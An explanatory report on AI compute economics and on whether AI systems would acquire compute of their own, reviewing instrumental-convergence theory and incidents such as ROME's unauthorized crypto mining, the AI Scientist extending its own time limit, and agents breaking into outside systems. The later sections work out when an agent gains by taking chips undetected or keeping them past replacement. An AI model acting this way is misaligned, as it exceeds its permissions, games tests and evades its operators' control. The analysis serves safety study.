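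Compute used for training and research brings in no money until it produces a better model, so developers depend on investors to pay for much of it in advance. Anthropic raised $30 billion in early 2026. At $10 to 13 billion per gigawatt, that would rent 2.3 to 3 gigawatts for a year without any revenue, roughly all the compute Anthropic was using. Investors are willing to pay because customers strongly prefer the best models, which Patel says bring in practically all the revenue. Compute also helps developers hire researchers. When Mark Zuckerberg recruited top researchers in 2025, he promised that Meta's lab would have as much compute as any in the industry.

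It is much harder to show that developers buy compute to keep it from rivals, because a contract that keeps compute from rivals usually also helps the developer serve its customers. OpenAI does watch its competitors' supply. One of its internal memos put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI. But some of the largest recent deals suggest that companies care more about money than about denying compute to rivals. Google rents its TPUs to Anthropic, although Anthropic's models compete with Google's Gemini. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center, although both companies sell chatbots.

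If a developer paid for chips, left them idle and refused to rent them out, that would be much stronger evidence of hoarding. For now, keeping chips from rivals looks mostly like a side effect of buying them to serve customers and do research.

### Why old chips can become more expensive

An H100 used to be worth about $2 an hour. If buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, it would be worth only what the same work would cost on a newer chip. Patel estimates that its price would then have fallen to about $1 an hour in 2026 and would fall to $0.70 in 2027.

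When new chips are sold out, the price of an old one depends on how much money it can earn. Better models raise that amount. GPT-5.4 uses fewer parameters than GPT-4 for each piece of text, so an H100 can produce more text with it, and customers will pay more for that text because it is better. Patel has seen AI companies rent H100s for two to three years at up to $2.40 an hour. An H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour, so the owner's margin rises from 30% at the old price to 42% at $2.40.

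Compute rents can't rise without limit. If a developer spends $40 billion on compute and earns $60 billion in revenue from it, a 50% increase in rents would eliminate the difference, and the developer would have to raise its own prices or make its models cheaper to run. An H100 would also lose value quickly if new chips became plentiful.

Expensive compute might also favor the developer with the best model. Suppose two models each use $1 of compute for a task, and the better one costs $2 while the other costs $1. If that compute becomes $1 more expensive, the prices rise to $3 and $2, so the better model costs 1.5 times as much as the other instead of twice as much. Economists call this the Alchian–Allen effect, and Dwarkesh Patel suggested in an interview he conducted that it could apply to AI.

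The effect is weaker if the better model needs more compute. In an example from Dylan Patel, an H100 produces half as many tokens with the better model as with the cheaper one. Higher rent then raises the compute cost of both models by the same percentage, so the better one gains no advantage.

### Early and late buyers

Developers that sign long contracts early keep their lower rates when rents rise. OpenAI has rented most of its compute on five-year contracts. A company that rents 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each instead of $2.40 saves about $350 million a year. The cloud company CoreWeave has over 98% of its compute on contracts longer than three years, according to Patel, so it can charge today's prices only for new capacity.

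Anthropic committed to much less compute because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared bankruptcy if revenue grew more slowly than expected. By the time revenue surged, Oracle and CoreWeave had already sold the capacity they were about to open. Anthropic had to turn to suppliers it would once have avoided, pay last-minute prices, or share revenue with cloud companies that ran its models on their own chips. In April 2026 it signed expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier.

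Anthropic also agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2. If the whole price were for Colossus 1, each H100-equivalent would cost $5.70 an hour. If Colossus 2 provided as much compute as Colossus 1, the rate would be $2.85, still more than the highest H100 price Patel had seen. Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

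Waiting seems to have raised Anthropic's costs more than it reduced its capacity. Patel expected Anthropic to have 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, only slightly less than OpenAI. Suppliers also consider a buyer's finances, and they refused to sign new deals with OpenAI for about four months while they doubted it could pay.

Chip designers compete for factory capacity in the same way. According to Patel, Nvidia secured its allocation at TSMC early, and Google is now struggling to get enough. Google designs its own chips, so it doesn't have to buy Nvidia's, but it still needs another company to manufacture its designs.

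### How long the leaders can outgrow everyone else

OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI illustrates where this leads with a simple example, in which two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the world's stock triples. After *t* years their share is

20% × (4/3)^*t*.

The table sets the world's initial stock at 100.

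| Years | World's stock | The two leaders | Everyone else | Leaders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% |
| 2.5 | 1,559 | 640 | 919 | 41% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% |

Everyone else's supply of compute would also grow, by about 50-fold, before starting to shrink late in the fifth year. After 5.6 years, the leaders would be using every chip in the world, and their compute could then grow only as fast as the total supply.

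The timing depends heavily on the two growth rates. If the world's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, as it has since 2022, the leaders would need about seven years to reach 80%, but three if it grew only 2.5-fold. Four or five developers growing this fast would use up the remaining supply sooner than two would.

### What a stock plateau would change

If the world's stock of compute stopped growing while the leading developers had 20% of it, one more year of fourfold growth would give them 80% and cut everyone else's compute by three-quarters. If chip production plateaued instead, they could keep growing at that rate slightly longer. In the earlier example of such a plateau, they would have 48% of the stock after one year and all of it before the end of the second.

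Other users would try to keep their chips, so prices would rise, and the companies that earned the most from each chip could pay the most. This would favor consolidation. Weaker developers might earn more by renting out their data centers than by running their own models, and a large company could get chips faster by buying a competitor than by ordering new ones.

If the stock of chips were fixed, developers would also have more reason to hoard them than they do now. A developer that gives up a contract today can usually rent other chips later at some price. With a fixed stock, it might never get back the chips it gave up, so it would have good reason to keep more than it currently needed.

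Companies would probably put more effort into designing their own chips to improve their chances of getting the replacements that factories still made. Altman once wanted to go further and build a network of factories. A single advanced factory can cost tens of billions of dollars (Fortune, 2024). He later said he would rather have TSMC "just build more capacity", according to Notebookcheck. Owning a factory would be more attractive to a developer if others could no longer expand, but a factory that produced enough chips would end the plateau.

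In the market for computer memory, one buyer's gain can already be another's loss. Samsung and SK Hynix have promised much of their output to cloud companies and AI projects. The research firm IDC expected PC shipments to fall by 11.3% in 2026 and average prices to rise by 17%, according to Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026).

In October 2026 Altman called it "quite terrible" that people keep scarce memory in their own computers and use it 5% of the time, as The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs* reports. He gave no source for the 5%. Memory shared in data centers can do more work, but PC owners would have to rent from cloud companies what they now own. After an angry reaction, Altman said he wanted everyone to be able to buy plenty of memory.

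Governments would probably intervene if the shortage threatened their own industries or armed forces. *OpenAI's Sam Altman concerned by possible effect of supply chain disruption* (Combs, 2026) describes Pax Silica, an alliance the United States already leads to make supply chains more reliable. So far its purpose is to protect supply, not to decide which companies get the chips. If the stock of chips were fixed, governments would face much more pressure to ration them.

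### Debt and the case for restraint

A long contract fixes a developer's costs but not its revenue. If a company rented $40 billion of compute a year expecting to earn $60 billion from it, but earned only $30 billion, it would lose $10 billion a year on the contract. Amodei's caution looked like a mistake in early 2026 because revenue grew so quickly, but it would have looked wise if growth had slowed.

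OpenAI has taken much larger risks. According to Globes, the Wall Street Journal calculated in late 2025 that OpenAI had committed to $650 billion of compute from Nvidia and Oracle alone, about 50 times its expected revenue that year. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, well below the $1.4 trillion it had announced earlier, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Massively Cuts Spending Plan as Reality Closes in*. The Indian Express cites a later estimate of about $750 billion. These totals may not cover exactly the same spending, but they show that even very large plans can change within months.

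Suppliers share the risk because they help finance their customers. Nvidia reported $164.5 billion of financial commitments, including up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data center in Ohio, according to *Investors worry the AI trade might lose Nvidia's largesse after Huang* (2026). The company expects about a quarter of its business in 2027 to come from AI labs it supports financially. If those labs ran into trouble, Nvidia could lose their orders and have to pay on its guarantees at the same time.

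*Nvidia loses its 'Godfather of AI' and now faces first big test* (Revell, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026, over a personal matter. Investors worried that his successor would offer customers less financing, and shares in several of those customers fell sharply. *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (Khaleej Times, 2026) adds that AI stocks were already weak because investors feared tighter regulation of data centers. The fall is therefore poor evidence about demand for compute, but it shows how much of the buildout depends on financing from Nvidia.

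Smaller cloud companies are more exposed. CoreWeave lost $709 million in the third quarter of 2026. The net debt of IREN, which also rents out AI chips, rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion, according to Fakti.bg.

### Altman's warning to chipmakers

On November 16, four days after Huang's resignation, Altman said that many chipmakers expect to sell most of their output to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others, but that these companies can't buy all of it. He was speaking to Reed Albergotti at an event hosted by the news outlet Semafor, and later reports drew on that interview. *‘Heroes have flaws’* (Constantin, 2026) covered it the same day, and *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) quoted the warning at length the next day. Altman had reportedly told Samsung managers earlier that AI companies' demand for memory was partly counted twice (Dobler, 2026, *Altman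 warnt Samsung vor doppelt gezählter KI-Nachfrage*).

Suppliers can double-count demand without anyone lying. Suppose a developer needs 10 gigawatts of chips and negotiates with three suppliers, each of which expects to provide 6. Together they plan and order memory for 18 gigawatts, although they can sell only 10. According to InternetUA's *Сем Альтман пояснив, чому неможливо уявити розвиток ШІ без Дженсена Хуанга* (2026), Altman noted that forecasting demand was easier when Nvidia was practically the only supplier.

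Suppliers report very strong demand. Micron has commitments for more than 75% of the memory it will ship in its 2027 financial year, and AMD says demand exceeds supply. In September, industry sources expected demand to keep rising despite Amodei's call to slow the development of frontier AI (Liu, 2026, *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand*). But double counting would also fill order books, so full order books can't rule it out unless the buyers are bound to pay. Rental prices are better evidence, because a developer that rents an H100 today probably needs it now. They suggest that the current shortage is real, but they are weak evidence of whether it will last until 2028.

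Altman has an interest in this too, since memory makers who expect less demand might charge OpenAI lower prices. But he said at the same event that the world had built too little memory capacity, and he still expects demand for compute to grow in the long run. His warning was about timing. If several suppliers deliver chips for the same expected orders, some will have to cut prices, and developers that signed long contracts during the shortage will pay more than those that waited.

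## The argument that an AI system would seek compute of its own

AI developers buy or rent compute and assign a share of it to each AI system they run. But many of these systems can now write programs, start jobs on other machines and ask people for things, so they could try to get more. Since 2008 several researchers have argued that a capable enough system would do so whatever its purpose, because compute helps with almost every goal. The argument supports fairly well the claim that a system would use or request more compute, but it needs much stronger assumptions to show that a system would take compute without permission and keep it.

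### From using compute to keeping it

Suppose a company gives a software agent 100 chips for a day. The agent could use all of them until the day is over, even if the last hours add little. It could ask for another 100, which leaves the decision to the company. It could take the extra chips without permission, for example by starting jobs under another team's account. Or it could hold compute that its operators can't withdraw, by copying itself to machines they don't control or disabling the command that stops its jobs.

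An argument for one of these acts need not support the next. An agent has reason to use or request chips if they are useful to it at all. It has reason to take them only if it also expects to gain more than it risks and nothing it learned in training stops it. It has reason to keep them only if it still has a use for compute after its permission ends. An agent might take chips but return them as soon as someone complains, or it might refuse to give up chips that it received legitimately.

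### The original argument

An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with other goals. Saying that a system has a goal here means only that it chooses actions according to how well they lead to some result, not that it has feelings. The classic argument comes from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which describes several instrumental goals and calls them drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

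*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of Omohundro's presentation of the paper, uses the example of a robot built to play chess. He argues that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He reasons that more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and that a robot whose only goal is to play chess has no reason to care who loses them.

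The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes it as the claim that a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue certain useful intermediate goals, whatever their final goals are. The paper also cites an earlier speculation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof.

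For compute, the argument has five premises:

1. The system has goals that reach beyond its current task.
2. More compute helps with most such goals.
3. The system can recognize this.
4. Acquiring compute costs the system less than it yields.
5. Nothing else the system values forbids it.

The first premise matters mainly for whether a system would hold on to compute. A system could request or take compute for its current task alone, because a single hard problem can use up any number of chips, as Minsky's example shows. The third premise is easy to accept for today's systems, since they can explain why more compute would help them.

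The second premise does not define what it means to help with a goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs such a definition. The natural one is that something helps if it makes success more likely. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor the main alternative, on which an action has to fit the goal, supports the dangerous conclusion. For example, unauthorized chips make success more likely if nothing else changes, but other things may change if the operators find out.

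### When an agent takes what it doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the argument into a mathematical model. In the model, the universe consists of regions, and an agent chooses an action in each region at every step. Some actions need resources and some produce them. The agent assigns a value to every possible final state of each region and picks the strategy with the highest total.

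Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one of the regions. Let *u* be the best total it can reach in the others without outside resources. If it can extract resources from the region it doesn't care about without a lasting loss, and those resources let it do better than *u*, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region.

An agent that cares about the region may still take its resources. It does so whenever they would raise its result elsewhere by more than the largest difference the state of the region can make to its total. Suppose the chips in someone else's data center would raise the agent's result elsewhere from 100 to 110. The agent takes them if the state of the data center can change its total by at most 5 points, and leaves them alone only if that state can change its total by at least 10.

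Some critics of Omohundro had argued that intelligent systems would become cooperative, because cooperation is also useful for most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agent in their model trades only as long as it gains more by trading than by using force. They accept that cooperation could be the easiest way for a machine to achieve its goals if it isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. This condition clearly applies to today's systems, which depend on their operators for chips, electricity and repairs, so they would usually do better to ask for resources than to take them.

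The model leaves out the most obvious reason to want compute, which is to think better. Its agent always finds the best strategy, however hard that is to calculate, so more compute would not improve its strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave this motive to future work on agents with limited abilities.

This is a common problem with idealized agents. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, note that AIXI, a theoretical agent with no limits on time or memory, would compute forever and never act if it were actually built. They cite a more realistic standard, bounded optimality, which is met by the best program that a particular machine can run. By this standard, extra compute never hurts, because a larger machine can run every program that a smaller one can. This holds only if the compute is free, so the fourth premise remains open.

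### What the theorem about power proves

The best-known mathematical result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which studies agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1.

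They define the power of a state *s* as

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V* is the total discounted reward an optimal policy collects from *s* onward, *R* is the reward for already being in *s*, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The first factor turns the total into an average per step. Power is therefore the average reward an agent can expect from a state if nobody knows yet what its goal will be.

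Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is ½, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

Turner and colleagues prove that optimal policies tend to keep options open. If one action leads to a copy of everything another leads to, and more, it is optimal for most reward functions. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward also tends to end up in the larger set of lasting outcomes. Suppose taking compute led to a choice among three lasting outcomes, and not taking it led to only one. If all four had independent random rewards, taking compute would be best 75% of the time. Being switched off is only one lasting outcome, so these agents usually avoid it.

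Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Most reassignments favor an action, in their sense, if it is better in at least as many of them as the other action is, so the majority can be small. The method gives every reassignment equal weight, although developers try to choose rewards that produce useful behavior. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

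The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment and that the environment has certain symmetries. It applies only to optimal policies, which Turner and colleagues concede even superhuman trained systems rarely have. A trained system has learned behavior that earned reward during training, but it does not necessarily try to maximize reward in every new situation. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalize, but they have not proved it. The claim that optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of others is also a conjecture.

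The theorem can also give even an optimal agent a reason not to take compute. If operators shut down any system that takes compute without permission, taking it leaves the agent with fewer lasting outcomes to choose from. An agent that prefers to keep its options open would then stay within the limits, at least as long as the operators would notice a violation.

### Goals drawn at random

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that the tendency to acquire compute is weaker than Bostrom claimed. He imagines an agent whose desires give each possible outcome a random value, independent of the values of all the others. In a single choice between two options, each is then equally likely to be better, so the agent has no general tendency to acquire compute.

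With three or more options, the agent tends to choose those that leave less to chance. Suppose one option has a certain result and two others each lead to one of four equally likely results. If the values follow a normal distribution, the certain option is best about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. Gallow also finds that the agent tends to preserve its desires and to prefer options that give it more choices later. He finds no tendency toward the other items on Bostrom's list, which include resource acquisition.

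Critics objected that real goals aren't random in this way. A system that values a world in which researchers cure a disease will also value most of the similar worlds with the same cure. They also objected that resources are useful for later choices, so a model of a single choice leaves out what makes them useful. Gallow responded by asking which other distribution of desires they would use.

The critics are right that the assumption of independent values matters a lot. Compute is useful because goals concern things that many outcomes have in common, such as whether a problem gets solved. Gallow's random desires mostly lack such patterns. But his question is fair, because nobody has measured what goals training tends to produce. Until someone does, it is unclear what "most goals" should mean.

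Two of the tendencies Gallow describes, towards having more choices later and towards leaving less to chance, also conflict when a system considers taking compute in secret. The chips would give it more choices later, but whether anyone finds out depends largely on chance. Gallow admits he doesn't know which tendency would be stronger in a particular decision.

### Goals that need little compute

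Many goals are easy to satisfy. A system that has to schedule ten meetings, for example, gains almost nothing from a thousand extra chips. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists more extreme exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

The usual reply is that a system can always use more compute to make sure that it has succeeded. Suppose the scheduling agent is 99.9% certain that its schedule is correct, and extra checks would raise this to 99.99%. If getting caught with unauthorized compute counts as failure, taking it makes sense only when the risk of getting caught is below about 0.09%. The reply therefore shows only that a system would still have some motive to take more compute when doing so carries almost no risk.

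Designers could also build a system that accepts any plan that meets a certain standard instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this is safe, because one way to meet the standard is to build a second, powerful system that pursues the goal without restraint. But the first system has no particular reason to choose this plan over a modest one, and for routine tasks the modest plan is much easier to find.

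Systems whose goals cover only their present task are another exception. In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent with a discount rate of 0 optimizes only for the next step, and the tendency to keep options open disappears. Omohundro's case for self-improvement also depends on a long future, since he argues that a more efficient algorithm brings benefits forever. A system whose goal ends within a day would gain almost nothing from improving itself in this way.

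This objection is strong against the idea that today's systems would hold compute indefinitely, but it will probably weaken. As time horizons grow, companies will give AI systems tasks that last months, and a system that cares only about its present task will still care about next month's compute.

### Training a system to respect limits

Developers can also undermine the fifth premise by training systems to respect the limits of their permissions, which Omohundro's phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" allows for. The result about Δ implies that a system with only a fixed aversion to taking compute will still take it once the chips are valuable enough. The training would therefore have to make the system treat permission as a condition that no gain can outweigh.

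Omohundro is skeptical that such training would work. In his talk he suggests that if designers gave a system an aversion to changing its own code, it might build another system to make the changes. Similarly, an agent that has learned not to start unauthorized jobs might persuade a second agent to start them.

An agent would work through another agent to get around a limit on its compute only if it had learned to avoid a particular action without learning to care about the limit itself. If it valued its operators' control over their compute, that would also be a reason not to work through another agent. The theorems can't show which of these a training method produces, so developers have to test their systems to find out.

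### What changes when hardware stops growing

Scarce compute is worth more, and a system can no longer get more of it by waiting. Suppose a task would take ten years on a system's present share of compute. If its computing capacity grows at a continuous rate *g*, the task takes

*T* = ln(1 + 10*g*)/*g* years.

At the growth rates used earlier, 3.3-fold a year for hardware and 3.5-fold for algorithms, *g* is about 2.45. The table shows how much time the system would save by doubling its share of compute at the start. The middle row uses the earlier formula for algorithms on constant hardware, with β = 1.

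| Case | Time to finish | With twice the compute | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and algorithms keep improving | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 3 months |
| Hardware stops, algorithms improve more slowly | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 14 months |
| Both stop | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |

A stop in hardware growth would therefore make the extra compute about four times as valuable to this system, measured in time saved. For a task that takes one month on the present share, doubling compute saves about two weeks in all three cases. The motive to seek compute would therefore grow only for goals that take years, which current systems are least likely to have.

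A shortage would also make compute harder to take unnoticed. An agent can use idle chips without slowing anyone down, but when every chip is in use, taking some slows someone else's job. Renting out 1,000 H100s at $2.40 an hour each brings in about $21 million a year, so their owner has good reason to look for missing capacity.

An AI system may find it easier to improve its algorithms than to acquire more chips. Halving the compute that a task needs is as good for the system as doubling its chips, and usually requires nobody's permission. Omohundro (2007) listed efficiency as a separate drive from resource acquisition. But further gains become harder once software is well optimized. In the training contest that METR used for its test, each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours. At that rate, a further doubling of speed would take about 1,100 hours.

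More efficient software doesn't remove an AI system's motive for getting compute. Better models made old H100s more valuable, and better algorithms might likewise give a system more use for additional chips, as long as it hasn't yet achieved its goal.

### An agent with a deadline and a fixed chip budget

An agent with one day to finish a job and a fixed number of chips has a clear reason to use them all. Suppose it has an 80% chance of finishing on time, or 95% if it doubles its compute by taking unauthorized chips. If its operators would cancel the job when they caught it, taking the chips improves its chance of finishing on time only if the chance of getting caught is below about 16% (1 − 0.80/0.95).

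Asking the operators for chips is often better than taking them without asking. If the operators grant half of such requests, asking raises the average chance of success to 87.5%, and taking chips without asking is better only if the chance of getting caught is below 8%. The agent could still take chips after a refusal, but the request might have alerted its operators.

A stop in hardware growth would hardly affect this agent directly, because it can't wait for new chips anyway. But compute would cost its operators more, so they might give it a smaller budget. A smaller budget would make the agent more likely to ask for chips, and might also make it more likely to take them. The argument doesn't support the last of the four acts, holding compute after the deadline, because the agent would gain nothing from it.

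### A research agent on a shared cluster

A research agent that works on one project for months can run more experiments by finding better algorithms or by getting more chips. Which it chooses depends partly on how the company divides its chips among agents. Suppose ten agents have ten chips each, and one finds a way to run its experiments with half the compute. If that agent keeps all ten chips, it can run twice as many experiments. If the company takes back the five chips the agent no longer needs and divides them equally among all ten agents, the agent can run only 10% more. The second rule gives the agent little reason to save compute and some reason to exaggerate its needs.

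The agent's motive also depends on whose research it values. Suppose two agents have ten chips each, and each agent's output is proportional to the square root of its compute, as in the earlier research formula when σ is 1. If one agent takes five of the other's chips, its own output rises by 22% and the other's falls by 29%, so their combined output falls by about 3%. Taking chips therefore helps an agent that cares only about its own project, but not one that cares about the company's research as a whole.

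If the cluster keeps growing, a shortage may end with the next delivery of chips. If the stock is fixed, one agent can get more only if another gets less, and the agents would compete much as the developers would. An agent would most likely hold on to compute in a mundane way, such as by keeping pointless jobs running so that the company doesn't assign the chips to other users who are waiting for them.

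### A system with a lasting goal that expects to be replaced

The argument is strongest for a system that wants some result years from now and expects its developer to replace it in six months. If the system expects its successor to pursue the same goal, it can leave its compute to the successor and has no reason to keep it from the operators. If the successor will have a different goal, the compute can serve the first system's goal after the replacement only if the operators can't withdraw it and a copy of that system, or another system with the same goal, keeps running.

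A rational system might not try to protect its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent can change its goal without failing to be instrumentally rational. A system could therefore let its developer change its goal without being irrational. This is a good argument against the idea that every intelligent system must resist such changes. It is less reassuring about a system that still has its old goal, cares about what happens in the world, and expects a worse result if a different system takes over.

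One effect of a stop in hardware growth would be that the system's hidden compute kept its value much better. If a system held 0.1% of the world's compute and the total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, its share would be about 400 times smaller after five years. In a stock plateau, its share would stay at 0.1% if it could replace failed chips as other owners do. Keeping its share matters most to a system whose goal depends on competing with others.

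On the other hand, slower AI progress would probably delay the replacement. The system could then work toward its goal for longer with the compute it was allowed to use, and it could lose that time if its operators caught it taking more.

Holding compute for years would also be difficult, because the system would have to get electricity, network access and replacements for failed chips without attracting attention.

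## What AI systems have done to get compute, and how much they could hold

At least two AI systems have taken computing resources that their developers had not given them. Nobody has published evidence that either one kept the resources after its developers stepped in. In tests, newer systems are much better at the separate steps of copying themselves to other machines. Renting chips to run a thousand copies might cost about $210 million a year, which is a lot for a system without a legal income but less than half a percent of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026.

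### An agent that mined cryptocurrency during training

In late 2025 a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent had used some of its chips to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. Mining means doing huge numbers of calculations in return for digital coins, and it can run on the same GPUs as AI training. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a long technical report on the model ROME, describes the incident in a few paragraphs. ROME is an open model that writes software and carries out other multi-step tasks. It is small by current standards, with 30 billion parameters according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*.

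ROME was trained partly by reinforcement learning. Each episode (a scored attempt at a task) took place in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent could run commands and code.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network, but the alerts kept returning at irregular times over several runs. Wang and colleagues compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. In one case it had also opened a remote connection from a cloud server to an outside machine. The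 agent had not been told to do any of this and did not need to do it to complete its tasks.

Wang and colleagues infer that agents can start doing such things spontaneously under reinforcement learning, and call this behavior "instrumental side effects" of using tools. The match between alerts and logs is fairly good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic, but much weaker evidence about why the agent took them.

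The team did not publish the logs, the number of episodes, the number of chips, how long the mining lasted, or what it earned. Its account also doesn't identify which version of the model was running. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered reporters' questions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

### Why the agent might have done it

Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to the argument about instrumental goals, which would suggest that ROME mined coins because money helps with almost any task. But coins would have helped ROME only if it could spend them on the task it was doing, and the team did not report that the agent spent or tried to spend any. The mining also used chips that the team needed for training.

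Wang and colleagues reported no link between mining and reward, although Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says the agent mined because it earned a higher score for doing so. If mining had raised the score, training should have made it more common over time, but the alerts followed no clear pattern.

The agent may simply have imitated its training data. ROME learned from about a million public software projects, from terminal sessions that developers had posted in forums, and from recordings of other AI models at work. This material probably includes mining programs and instructions for setting up remote connections. An agent that has learned many sequences of commands may occasionally produce one unrelated to its task. Live Science also mentions training data as a possible source of the behavior.

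It is also possible that the agent ran somebody else's malicious code. The team built many of its training tasks from more than 20,000 public software repositories, and criminals sometimes hide mining programs in public software. Wang and colleagues write that the agent itself initiated the relevant steps, which counts against this explanation. But an agent that installed an infected program would also have initiated the step that started the mining.

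The account that received the coins could help distinguish these explanations. If its address already appeared in a public program, the agent probably copied the program or ran it unknowingly. If the agent had created a new account and later tried to use the coins, that would be strong evidence that it was seeking resources. The team could also check whether episodes with mining received higher scores than similar episodes without it.

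Imitation seems the most likely explanation, because it fits the irregular timing and the lack of connection to the tasks. But the published evidence is too limited to rule out the other explanations.

Whatever the cause, the agent took compute that the team had assigned to training, and it did so without permission. This is the third of the four acts (using, requesting, taking and keeping compute). The outside connection could have been a step towards the fourth, but Wang and colleagues did not report that the agent copied itself or kept control of any machine. They responded by restricting the agent more tightly and training it on examples of safe behavior, including tasks in which they had planted security traps.

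### A program that changed its own time limit

The earlier case, from 2024, involved the AI Scientist, a program built by the Japanese company Sakana AI that used language models to propose research ideas, write and run experiments, and draft papers about the results. Its developers limited how long each experiment could run. When some experiments took too long, the AI Scientist edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

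In another run, it wrote code that kept starting new copies of the program until a person intervened. It also once saved its work so often that the files took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

Changing the time limit counts as taking compute, but on a very small scale, since the program gained extra hours on a machine it was already using. The change had an obvious use, because the experiment could not finish without it, whereas the restarts and the oversized files look more like programming mistakes. Sakana AI had put the limit in code that the program could edit, so the case is little evidence of whether the system would have tried to get past a limit it could not rewrite.

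The AI Scientist is better evidence for the instrumental argument than ROME, even though its behavior was less alarming. It took a resource that helped with its task, as the argument predicts, while ROME's mining did not appear to help with its task.

### Incidents in 2026 with other aims

The most serious incident of 2026 involved far more computing power, but the agents don't seem to have been seeking compute. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

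In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, was scored. Early accounts had assumed that the agents were looking for the test's answers, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for them.

METR based this on an investigation in which two of its employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, so they could have examined only part of the record closely. But both explanations concern the test rather than a search for chips. Still, breaking into a company's computers gives an intruder some use of them, and an agent that wanted compute could use the same skills.

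Anthropic has reported similar incidents. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 could not reach the target of a security exercise and instead broke into an outside organization's system, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. SecurityWeek reports that the model gained administrator access and changed account settings to make the system easier to reach. The session ended only when the model had used up its allotment. The model's aim in taking this unauthorized access was to complete the exercise.

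Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026) lists cases in which an earlier version of the model edited files without permission and took down costly evaluation jobs. Taking down other people's evaluation jobs wastes compute, but the model gains none unless it then uses the chips itself.

| Case | Apparent aim | What the system did to get compute |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, 2024 | Finish an experiment | Took extra running time |
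| ROME, 2025 | Unclear | Took chips assigned to training |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | Learn how a test was scored | Entered other people's machines, but not to get compute |
| Claude Opus 4.6, disclosed in 2026 | Complete a security exercise | Entered other people's machines, but not to get compute |
| Earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Carry out a request | Destroyed work without any known gain |

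None of these cases is a clear example of a system holding compute that its operators could not withdraw. We also can't learn much from them about requests for compute, because a system that asks for more chips and accepts the answer doesn't cause an incident.

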